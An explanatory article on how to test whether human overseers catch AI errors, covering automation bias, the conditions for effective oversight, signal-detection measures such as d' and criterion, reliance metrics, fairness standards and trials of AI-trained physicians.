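# Testing whether human overseers can catch AI errors

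## What a human overseer of AI is asked to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning a person to check what an AI system produces and to correct or stop the system when it is wrong. The overseer may be a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked, a recruiter reviewing a ranked list of applicants, or a civil servant signing off an automated decision. Lawmakers rely heavily on human oversight. The researcher Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring. These requirements don't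 establish whether overseers catch errors, a question organisations usually answer with training records.

### A referee with a draft to sign

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and issues a written ruling within 30 days. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a new process in which a Google-run AI tool reviews the hearing material, checks the relevant law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must sign off on. A later opinion piece in the same publication reports that the tool is now in use.

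Officials expect the tool to draft a ruling in five minutes, with human review adding ten to thirty minutes. A ruling without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours. The state's contract with Google requires a 90% success rate, measured by whether state workers find the tool's decision correct, and the state hopes for somewhat better. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director says that these problems no longer occur. The referee has half an hour or less to check a fluent draft against the hearing file and work out whether the draft is wrong.

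According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and says that staff will make all the decisions.

### Where the check can fail

If the Nevada tool drafts a ruling against a warehouse worker for unexplained absences and leaves out a doctor's letter in the file, the referee has to notice the omission and judge correctly whether the letter changes the outcome under Nevada law. The referee also needs the authority and the practical means to reject the draft, and has to act in time, because a correction is worth much less once the ruling has gone out and the worker has missed a rent payment. Oversight can fail at any one of these steps even if all the others go well.

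Noticing depends on more than attentiveness. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the relevant cues reach the overseer, and whether the overseer picks them out and reads them correctly. If the referee's screen shows the draft without the file behind it, even a careful referee cannot see the doctor's letter.

An overseer can also read a wrong answer and accept it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles a 45-question test on the rules of SNAP, the American food stamp programme. They advise applicants and do not decide claims, but they too must weigh a machine's answer against their own knowledge. Thirty-one worked unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. The researchers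 scored the replies against a ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when someone marks an output or a review decision. Two experts in SNAP quality control had each confirmed the answers used here.

Unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time on the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5%. The fall was steepest on the easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, though only four of the 35 were easy. Many caseworkers evidently accepted answers they would have rejected, or never thought of, on their own. Gosciak and colleagues suspect that they lacked the confidence to overrule the chatbot. Some may have been inattentive, since more than a third failed an attention check, but the results for those who passed were in the same direction.

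Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or despite contrary evidence. In one definition that Sterz and colleagues cite, people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias is most likely with a system that usually works well, because a busy person then has good reason to attend to other things. The habit grows stronger if nothing bad follows for a while. This is a problem for a safeguard, because overseers get less practice at catching errors as the AI system improves.

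Overseers can lack the authority to override a system in practice, even where the rules grant it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which is responsible for data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the Polish public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to override the classification, but they also had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to use that power. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so an adviser could recognize that a job seeker was misclassified and still be unable to correct it.

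EDPS points to agencies that handle too many decisions to check each one, so their staff review a sample afterward. A reviewer may then find an error in a welfare decision too late to prevent the harm.

The main subject here is noticing and judging, which happen in a person's mind, where an inspector cannot observe them. An inspector can still test the reject button, ask how long a review may take, and find out what happened to the last adviser who used an override.

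### What makes oversight effective

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They then ask what a person needs in order to reduce it, and arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives an overseer only a "pseudo-option".
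- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what risk is imminent, and which action would avert it. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone affected. A racist who oversees university admissions might have the other three conditions in full and use them to do harm.

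On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. The first three together amount to moral responsibility for the outcome, so Sterz and colleagues also describe effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They deliberately leave competence off the list because it roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover. Competence does make the conditions easier to meet.

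The conditions help identify why oversight failed. The Polish advisers lacked causal power. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran between 2016 and 2019, matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review. EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions, since staff had the theoretical power and understanding to intervene. It traces those intentions to performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy, which suggests that an employer can undermine overseers' intentions even when none of them is malicious.

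The account given by Sterz and colleagues doesn't show how to tell whether a particular referee is any good. They deliberately leave its key words, "sufficient" and "fitting", vague because different settings demand different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to say how much is enough. Without watching the referee work, a manager could conclude that a trained referee with file access and a reject button meets every condition on the list, and still not know whether the referee has enough epistemic access to recognise a wrong draft.

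Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so an overseer who has every advantage but never stops an error is ineffective.

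The framework separates three ways of reducing harm, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for instance when a claimant's income records contradict the income declared. This requires the system to detect when it has reached its limits, and EDPS warns against assuming that it will. In error detection, the system carries on, and the overseer has to identify the inadequate output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the overseer corrects bad outputs and keeps good ones reliably enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

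Measuring synergy includes the harm an overseer does by rejecting correct outputs, which discussions of safeguards tend to leave out. In the SNAP experiment, caseworkers using a chatbot that was 96 to 100% accurate scored 76%, compared with 49% for their unaided colleagues. They would have scored much higher by copying every suggestion.

Oversight should be judged by the harm it prevents, but that is hard to observe because it requires knowing what would have happened without the overseer. Errors caught are easier to count. Catching an error is not enough to prevent harm, since an overseer who detects a wrong draft may lack the power to change it. In ordinary review work, though, an overseer has to detect a wrong output before they can prevent harm from it.

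### Three kinds of evidence about an overseer

An organisation can offer three kinds of evidence that its overseers do their job. It can show that it gave them training, written instructions, access to files and formal authority. It can use logs to show what they approved and overrode and how long they spent on each case. It can also show which errors they caught, though this evidence is by far the rarest.

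Training and instructions may help overseers catch errors, but two people can take the same course and earn the same certificate yet differ greatly in skill.

Records of how often overseers follow an AI system can mislead, because the same rate of agreement can result from catching every error or none. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS treats this figure as a reason to doubt how independently the officers judged. It may well be one, but it doesn't show how many errors they caught. Suppose officers follow such a system in 950 of 1,000 cases. If the system was wrong in 50 cases and the officers overrode exactly those, they caught every error. If it was wrong in 200 and the officers overrode 50 assessments that were right, they caught none and added 50 errors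 of their own.

Frequent disagreement with an AI is no better evidence of good oversight than frequent agreement. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the algorithm. They said they differed from the algorithm because it relied too heavily on historical data and didn't account for context. This is good evidence that automation bias is not universal, but it doesn't show whether the caseworkers or the scores were right.

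Time spent is no better a measure of whether overseers catch errors. In the SNAP experiment, the typical question took 37 seconds with a chatbot suggestion and 38 without, although the suggestions greatly raised accuracy in some cases and greatly lowered it in others. Asking the caseworkers how reliable the chatbot was would not have helped either, because their estimates were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

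Measuring what an overseer caught means comparing their decisions with ground truth, so the result changes when their ability changes. The basic measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer identifies as wrong, but it means little without a count of the correct outputs that the same person rejected. Ordinary work rarely provides either number, because a wrong draft that the overseer missed looks the same in the records as a correct draft that they rightly approved, unless somebody reopens the case. This is why researchers are interested in planting known errors and building test cases with settled answers.

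The results then depend on the quality of the ground truth. Under Nevada's 90% requirement, for example, a decision is correct if state workers deem it correct. If those workers share the referees' blind spots, an error that both would miss counts as a success for the tool. Having two experts confirm each answer separately, as in the SNAP study, is a stronger check. It suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether a pensioner may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Other tasks call for discretion. EDPS gives the example of deciding whether language is toxic, where the answer varies with the community affected, and advises that overseers of such tasks at least have criteria for a good decision. Scores on these tasks partly measure agreement with whoever wrote the criteria.

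### Errors that no single case shows

The errors discussed so far are wrong outputs in single cases, like the draft without the doctor's letter. Other failures appear only across many cases. A tool might recommend denial somewhat more often for claimants with limited English, even though each denial looks defensible from its case file. A referee who sees a few appeals a day has almost no chance of noticing this pattern, more because they see so few cases than because of any failing of their own.

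*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar record by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, separates the individual risks of software that matches applicants to jobs from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination. Gaube and colleagues accordingly divide the work of oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, people halt or change single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they examine data from days or weeks and compare how the system treats different groups, which can lead to retraining or redesign. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties. One person may work in more than one layer, as when a radiologist corrects a report and also tells the developers that the same mistake keeps recurring.

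The British plan to let a model choose which benefit claims to review shows why the division matters. A caseworker might decide every selected claim correctly and still not know whether the model selects some groups too often, because the caseworker never sees the claims it passed over. To find out, someone has to compare selection rates between groups across all claimants.

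## Detection rate, false alarms and other measures of an overseer

An overseer who must pass or reject an AI output can catch an error, miss an error, pass a correct output, or reject a correct output by mistake. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 draft rulings on benefit appeals, 50 of which are wrong. The overseer catches 30 of the 50 wrong drafts and also rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer passes | Total |
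|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | 30 (error caught) | 20 (error missed) | 50 |
| Draft is correct | 95 (correct output rejected) | 855 (correct output passed) | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Psychologists call these outcomes hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The last name is confusing here, because an overseer makes a "correct rejection" by approving a correct draft. The overseer is rejecting the idea that the draft contains an error.

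The overseer rejects 30 of the 50 wrong outputs, so the detection rate, H, is 0.60. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects, which is 95 out of 950, or 0.10. Each rate comes from a single row of the table, so neither depends directly on prevalence, the share of outputs that are wrong (5% here). Other useful figures do depend on it. Only 30 of the 125 rejections are justified, so colleagues who handle them will see about three false alarms for every real error. Of the 875 outputs that the overseer passes, 20 (2.3%) are wrong, compared with 5% before the review.

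A test also has to define what counts as catching an error. An overseer might reject a draft over a misquoted date and never notice that a doctor's letter is missing. If every rejection of a wrong output counts as a catch, a generally suspicious overseer gets credit for lucky rejections. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested language models as overseers and checked whether each rejection of a wrong output named the requirement that the output broke, which 98% did.

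The harm done by the 95 false alarms depends on what happens to a rejected draft. If a second official reviews it again and decides correctly, the agency loses time and 20 errors remain. If each draft is a yes-or-no decision and the overseer has the last word, every wrong rejection turns a right decision into a wrong one. The agency then makes 115 mistakes (20 missed and 95 new), compared with 50 without the overseer, even though the overseer catches most of the AI's errors.

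Real reviewers can lower a system's accuracy in this way. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. While the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians were right 81% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards of success: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. If the overseer's word is final, the overseer in the example fails the first standard, with 88.5% of decisions right against the AI's 95%. The table doesn't show whether the overseer meets the second, because it doesn't include what the overseer would have decided without the AI.

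### Ability and readiness to object

A detection rate of 60% might mean that the overseer often fails to recognise errors, or that they recognise many errors but hesitate to report them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, separates these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight, with the AI's error as the signal. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given how strong the evidence for it seems. Sensitivity is usually measured by discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and response bias by the criterion, c.

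In signal detection theory, every draft arouses some suspicion in the overseer, who rejects any draft that arouses more than a set threshold. Wrong drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong drafts read smoothly and some correct ones look odd. In the usual version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for wrong drafts and another of the same width for correct drafts. The distance between the two peaks is d′, and the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them is c, both measured in standard deviations.

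Nobody can observe the curves, but the two rates are enough to work out both numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for a rate of one half, positive for higher rates and negative for lower ones. For the overseer in the example, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. So d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and c is half of 1.28 − 0.25, or about 0.51.

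A d′ of 0 would mean that the overseer rejects wrong and correct drafts at the same rate, as someone tossing a coin would. A positive c means that the overseer leans towards passing drafts. (The sign depends on what a researcher treats as the signal. In work that treats good advice as the signal, a positive c can mean a tendency to reject it.)

An overseer can catch more errors by lowering their threshold for rejecting drafts, without getting any better at recognising wrong ones. With a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 1, an overseer would catch about 20 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject about 37 correct drafts. If a manager told the same person to be tougher and c fell to 0, they would catch about 39 errors, nearly twice as many, but wrongly reject about 210 correct drafts.

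Chen and colleagues had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation came with an account of the checks that another AI claimed to have made, and the researchers varied how detailed the account was. The detection rate stayed between 99.3% and 100% across the five models, but in the most extreme case, one model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. That model ended up rejecting nearly everything, yet its detection rate alone would have made it look like an excellent overseer.

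In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and showed some of them an AI's recommendation first. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present, but neither their accuracy nor their d′ differed significantly from that of people without AI. The way a screen presents advice can therefore move people's threshold without changing how often they are right. Because participants were looking for a theme rather than an AI error, the results don't show how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

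### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with work-sample tests of how people use AI, gives a formula that amounts to this:

β* = (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (stakes in a correct output ÷ stakes in a wrong one)

The stakes in a correct output are the value of passing it plus the loss from rejecting it. The stakes in a wrong output are the value of catching it plus the loss from missing it. The overseer should reject an output when the signs they see are at least β* times as likely in a wrong output as in a correct one, where β* is the decision threshold.

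Correct drafts in the example outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so if the stakes are equal, the overseer should object only to signs that are at least 19 times as likely in a wrong draft as in a correct one. The overseer's actual threshold is about 2.2 times as likely, which is *e* raised to the power d′ × c. That would be the best threshold if the stakes in a wrong draft were nearly nine times those in a correct one. This may well be true where a missed error leaves a family without income and a wrong rejection takes half an hour of an official's time.

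With equal stakes, an overseer with a d′ of 1.53 can contribute very little. At the best threshold, they would reject about ten drafts, around six of them wrong, and the total number of errors would fall from 50 to about 47. Encouraging them to reject more drafts would raise that total. To reduce errors much further, the overseer would have to get better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones, perhaps through more knowledge or better access to the case file. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a model of advice-taking. A neutral response bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, but when the AI is more accurate, people do better if they lean towards accepting its advice.

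These calculations assume bell curves of equal width, which may not describe a real overseer. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains an alternative measure, A′, which doesn't rely on bell curves and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. The overseer in the example scores about 0.85 on this measure.

d′ and c also can't be calculated when a rate is 0 or 1, as often happens in short tests, because z is then infinite. A common correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes, adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the total in each rate. Someone who catches all five errors in a test then gets a detection rate of 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. But the correction can overstate an overseer's ability when correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones. For someone who approves all 1,000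 drafts, 50 of them wrong, it gives a detection rate of 0.5 out of 51, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 out of 951, and a d′ of about 0.94. Anyone who reports d′ should therefore report the four raw counts with it.

### Override rate, accuracy, review time and agreement

Organisations seldom have those four counts, but they do have logs, and figures drawn from the logs can hide large differences between overseers. The table compares the overseer in the example with one who rejects 125 drafts at random and one who approves everything. Its figures apply when the overseer's decision is final.

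| Overseer | Drafts rejected | Final decisions right | Errors caught | Correct drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer in the example | 125 | 88.5% | 30 | 95 |
| Rejects 125 at random | 125 | about 84% | about 6 | about 119 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0 |

The example overseer and the random one both have an override rate of 12.5%, although one catches about five times as many errors as the other. Comparing the override rate with the AI's known error rate helps only in extreme cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers the oversight of AI-written software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". Such an operator might actually read every output carefully and recognise no errors, but either way they catch none. A more plausible override rate proves much less, since someone who rejected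 50 drafts at random would match the AI's 5% error rate exactly and catch only two or three of its errors. Because a high rate can mislead too, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases.

The person who approves everything has the highest accuracy. They are right 95% of the time because the AI is, and would be right 99% of the time if only 1% of drafts were wrong. Accuracy matters to the people who receive the decisions, but it is a poor measure of whether the overseer can detect errors. It can also rise simply because people trust the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations affected people's willingness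 to follow right and wrong advice about equally, so there was no sign that they helped people tell them apart. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Review time can show that a review was too short to be done properly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Times that short give an auditor reason to doubt that the officers examined the system's reasoning, even without a detection rate. Longer times are harder to interpret. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, and those who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds, with no significant difference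 in accuracy. In the benefits example, the overseer who rejects drafts at random could keep each one open for ten minutes first, and the logged times would look the same as a careful colleague's.

Agreement between reviewers is an attractive measure because it seems to need no ground truth. Two people review the same drafts, and a manager counts how often they make the same decision. If two overseers like the one in the example work independently, they will agree on about 80% of drafts. But two people who each reject 125 drafts at random will agree on about 78%, and two who approve everything will agree on all of them. Statisticians can subtract the agreement expected by chance, which would distinguish the two overseers from the pair rejecting at random. This correction doesn't help when both reviewers miss the same kinds of errors.

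*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) distinguishes two measures of agreement with an AI. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is how often people who first disagreed with the system changed their answer to match it. The overseer in the example has an agreement fraction of 87.5%, but might have reached some of those answers without the AI. The switch fraction excludes such cases, though it still counts a switch from a right answer to a wrong one the same as a switch from wrong to right.

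### What the overseer would have decided alone

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate good switches from bad ones. Their method has the person answer alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. They set aside cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice, since nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two measures cover the rest:

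- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person adopted correct advice, out of all those in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person kept a correct answer, out of all those in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach 1 on both, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

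The measures can show why an overseer misses errors. If an overseer working alone would have decided 40 of the example's 50 wrong-draft cases correctly, but keeps only 30 of those answers after seeing the AI's drafts, their RSR is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Half of their 20 misses are cases where the AI's draft led them to abandon a right answer. A second overseer, who would have decided only 30 correctly alone and keeps all 30 answers, has an RSR of 1, and all 20 of their misses are cases they would have got wrong anyway. Both overseers have a detection rate of 0.60. The first might benefit from seeing the AI's answer later or having more confidence to overrule it, whereas the second needs to know more about benefits law.

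RAIR does the same for false alarms. Suppose the overseer, working alone, would have decided 190 of the 950 cases the AI got right wrongly. If the AI's drafts lead them to the right decision in 95 of those 190, their RAIR is 0.5. The other 95 are the false alarms.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Half of the participants saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. RAIR was 39% in that group and 30% in the other, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while RSR was about 70% in both. Final accuracy did not differ significantly (56% and 54%), so comparing accuracy alone would have revealed little of the difference in RAIR. Researchers have since used the measures with professionals. For example, physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026)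 scored about 64% on RAIR and 65% on RSR.

RSR can't replace the detection rate, because it leaves out errors that the person and the AI both make. In the second version of the example, all 20 missed errors are of this kind, so the overseer still has a perfect RSR. Asking for an unaided first answer also takes time, and it may change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In the last part of the heart-recording study, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who had to answer first did worse than those who saw the AI's verdict from the start. A score from a two-step test may therefore be a poor guide to work where the AI's answer is visible from the start.

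### When the error is unfairness

All of these measures depend on knowing which outputs are wrong, but people may disagree about whether an output is unfair even when they have all the facts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory can still describe how overseers detect unfairness, once someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that no system can satisfy all of the several definitions of fairness at once.

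Equalized odds and statistical parity, two standards of fairness, can conflict. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and that 60 in the first group and 30 in the second meet its requirements. A hiring tool shortlists exactly those 90 people. The tool is fair under equalized odds, which compares error rates across groups, because it makes no errors in either group. It is unfair under statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates, because it selects 60% of one group and 30% of the other. Shortlisting 45 people from each group would satisfy statistical parity but violate equalized odds, because the tool would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first group and accept 15 unqualified people from the second.

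An overseer who flags the original shortlist has therefore caught an error under one standard and raised a false alarm under the other. Their d′ could be high or low depending on the tester's standard. Even the figures of 60 and 30 are open to dispute, since the job's requirements may put one group at an unjustified disadvantage.

A tester who judges fairness by selection rates still has to decide how large a gap is unfair. A traditional threshold in American employment practice is the four-fifths rule, which says a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool's ratio is 50%, so it fails this test. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes such thresholds as often arbitrary. A small change in the threshold can turn an overseer's hit into a false alarm, even though the shortlist and their judgement stay the same.

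Group standards also reduce the number of cases that a tester can score, because an overseer has to judge a batch of decisions together. If 1,000 hiring decisions come in batches of 100, the overseer makes only ten judgements, and perhaps one or two of the batches are unfair. One or two unfair batches are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

Measurement is easier when researchers can set the fair result in advance. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with each of its five answers already marked right or wrong. The work carried a grade of 5 out of 10, but the version shown to some teachers deserved an 8 and the version shown to others deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then measured how far each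 teacher's own grade fell from the deserved one. When the grade was too harsh, the gap was an estimated 22% larger if teachers believed that an AI had given it. When the grade was too generous, its stated source made no significant difference. Averaging both kinds of error would have understated how often a harsh AI grade survives review.

The teachers had a marking scheme that determined the correct mark, but there is no equivalent for deciding whether the hiring tool should satisfy statistical parity or equalized odds. A tester can pick one and measure how reliably an overseer applies it, though an overseer with a perfect score may still approve decisions that are unfair by the other.

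## Whether training and experience show that an overseer can catch errors

Employers who want to show that an overseer is competent tend to produce a course certificate or a CV. European organisations have an added reason to run courses, since Article 4 of the EU AI Act deals with AI literacy. Employers assume that someone who has learned how AI systems go wrong, or who has done the job for twenty years, will recognise a wrong output. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving trained and experienced people work that contains errors.

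### Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The journal NEJM AI published the trial in 2026, and the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives the main figures.

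Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and they could also consult ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Under the scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

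Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference reported in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the damage that a wrong recommendation did, because three of the six cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If the physicians did as well as their colleagues on those three, the whole loss came from the other three, where scores would have been about 28 points lower. Some physicians also never saw the errors. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial doesn't yield a detection rate, because a physician who got a flawed case right may have spotted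 the error or may never have opened the recommendation.

A training register would have listed all 44 physicians as qualified, but errors in the advice still lowered their scores considerably. The trial can't show whether the course helped them because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 28, in which case the course would have prevented half the loss. Measuring the course's effect would take four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each split between flawed and unaltered advice. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

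### What access to a good model shows

The same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, seems more favorable to training. Fifty-eight physicians who had taken AI training worked through up to six cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the rest, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent roughly ten minutes on each case.

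That is a large benefit, but it comes from using a model that was mostly right. The model alone beat the physicians who used it by 11.5 points, so a physician who copied every answer would have scored very well. Still, LUMS reports that the physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi explains that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. A physician who could reliably recognize those cases would be a valuable overseer, but the average score doesn't identify such physicians.

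LUMS concludes that training in how to evaluate AI output critically is essential. That may be true, but this trial doesn't directly support it, because both groups had the training. Comparison with a similar American-style trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, doesn't settle the question. In that trial, 50 physicians scored about the same with GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%), although the model alone scored 92%. The difference between the two trials might reflect the Pakistani physicians' training, but it might equally reflect the lower score of their colleagues without AI (42.6%), which left far more room for improvement.

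In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again planting errors in the advice for three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

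Because both groups had taken the training, the gain must have come from the display. The physicians would presumably lose that gain if their hospital removed the traffic light. They might do worse than they would without the display on a case where the rating models shared ChatGPT's mistake and the light was green. An employer relying on this result would therefore have to test the overseer and the display together. The trial also can't show which part of the display helped, since the same physicians saw both parts.

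### Training judged by later behaviour

Employers have been training people to spot fraudulent email for longer, and they can test the result by sending fake messages. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent 19,789 employees one fake message each per month, using ten different messages in all. Employees failed if they clicked on the link in the message.

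All of these employees had to take an online security course every year, with videos and quizzes that dealt heavily with phishing. Those who had finished it in the past month failed about as often as those who had finished it more than a year earlier. Earlier research suggests that what people learn from such courses fades within months, so the recent group should have clicked less often.

The course may still have had some benefit. Ho and colleagues had no group that had never been required to take it, so their data could not show an improvement that lasted for years and reached everyone. But the completion date, which is what a personnel system records, did not predict who would click.

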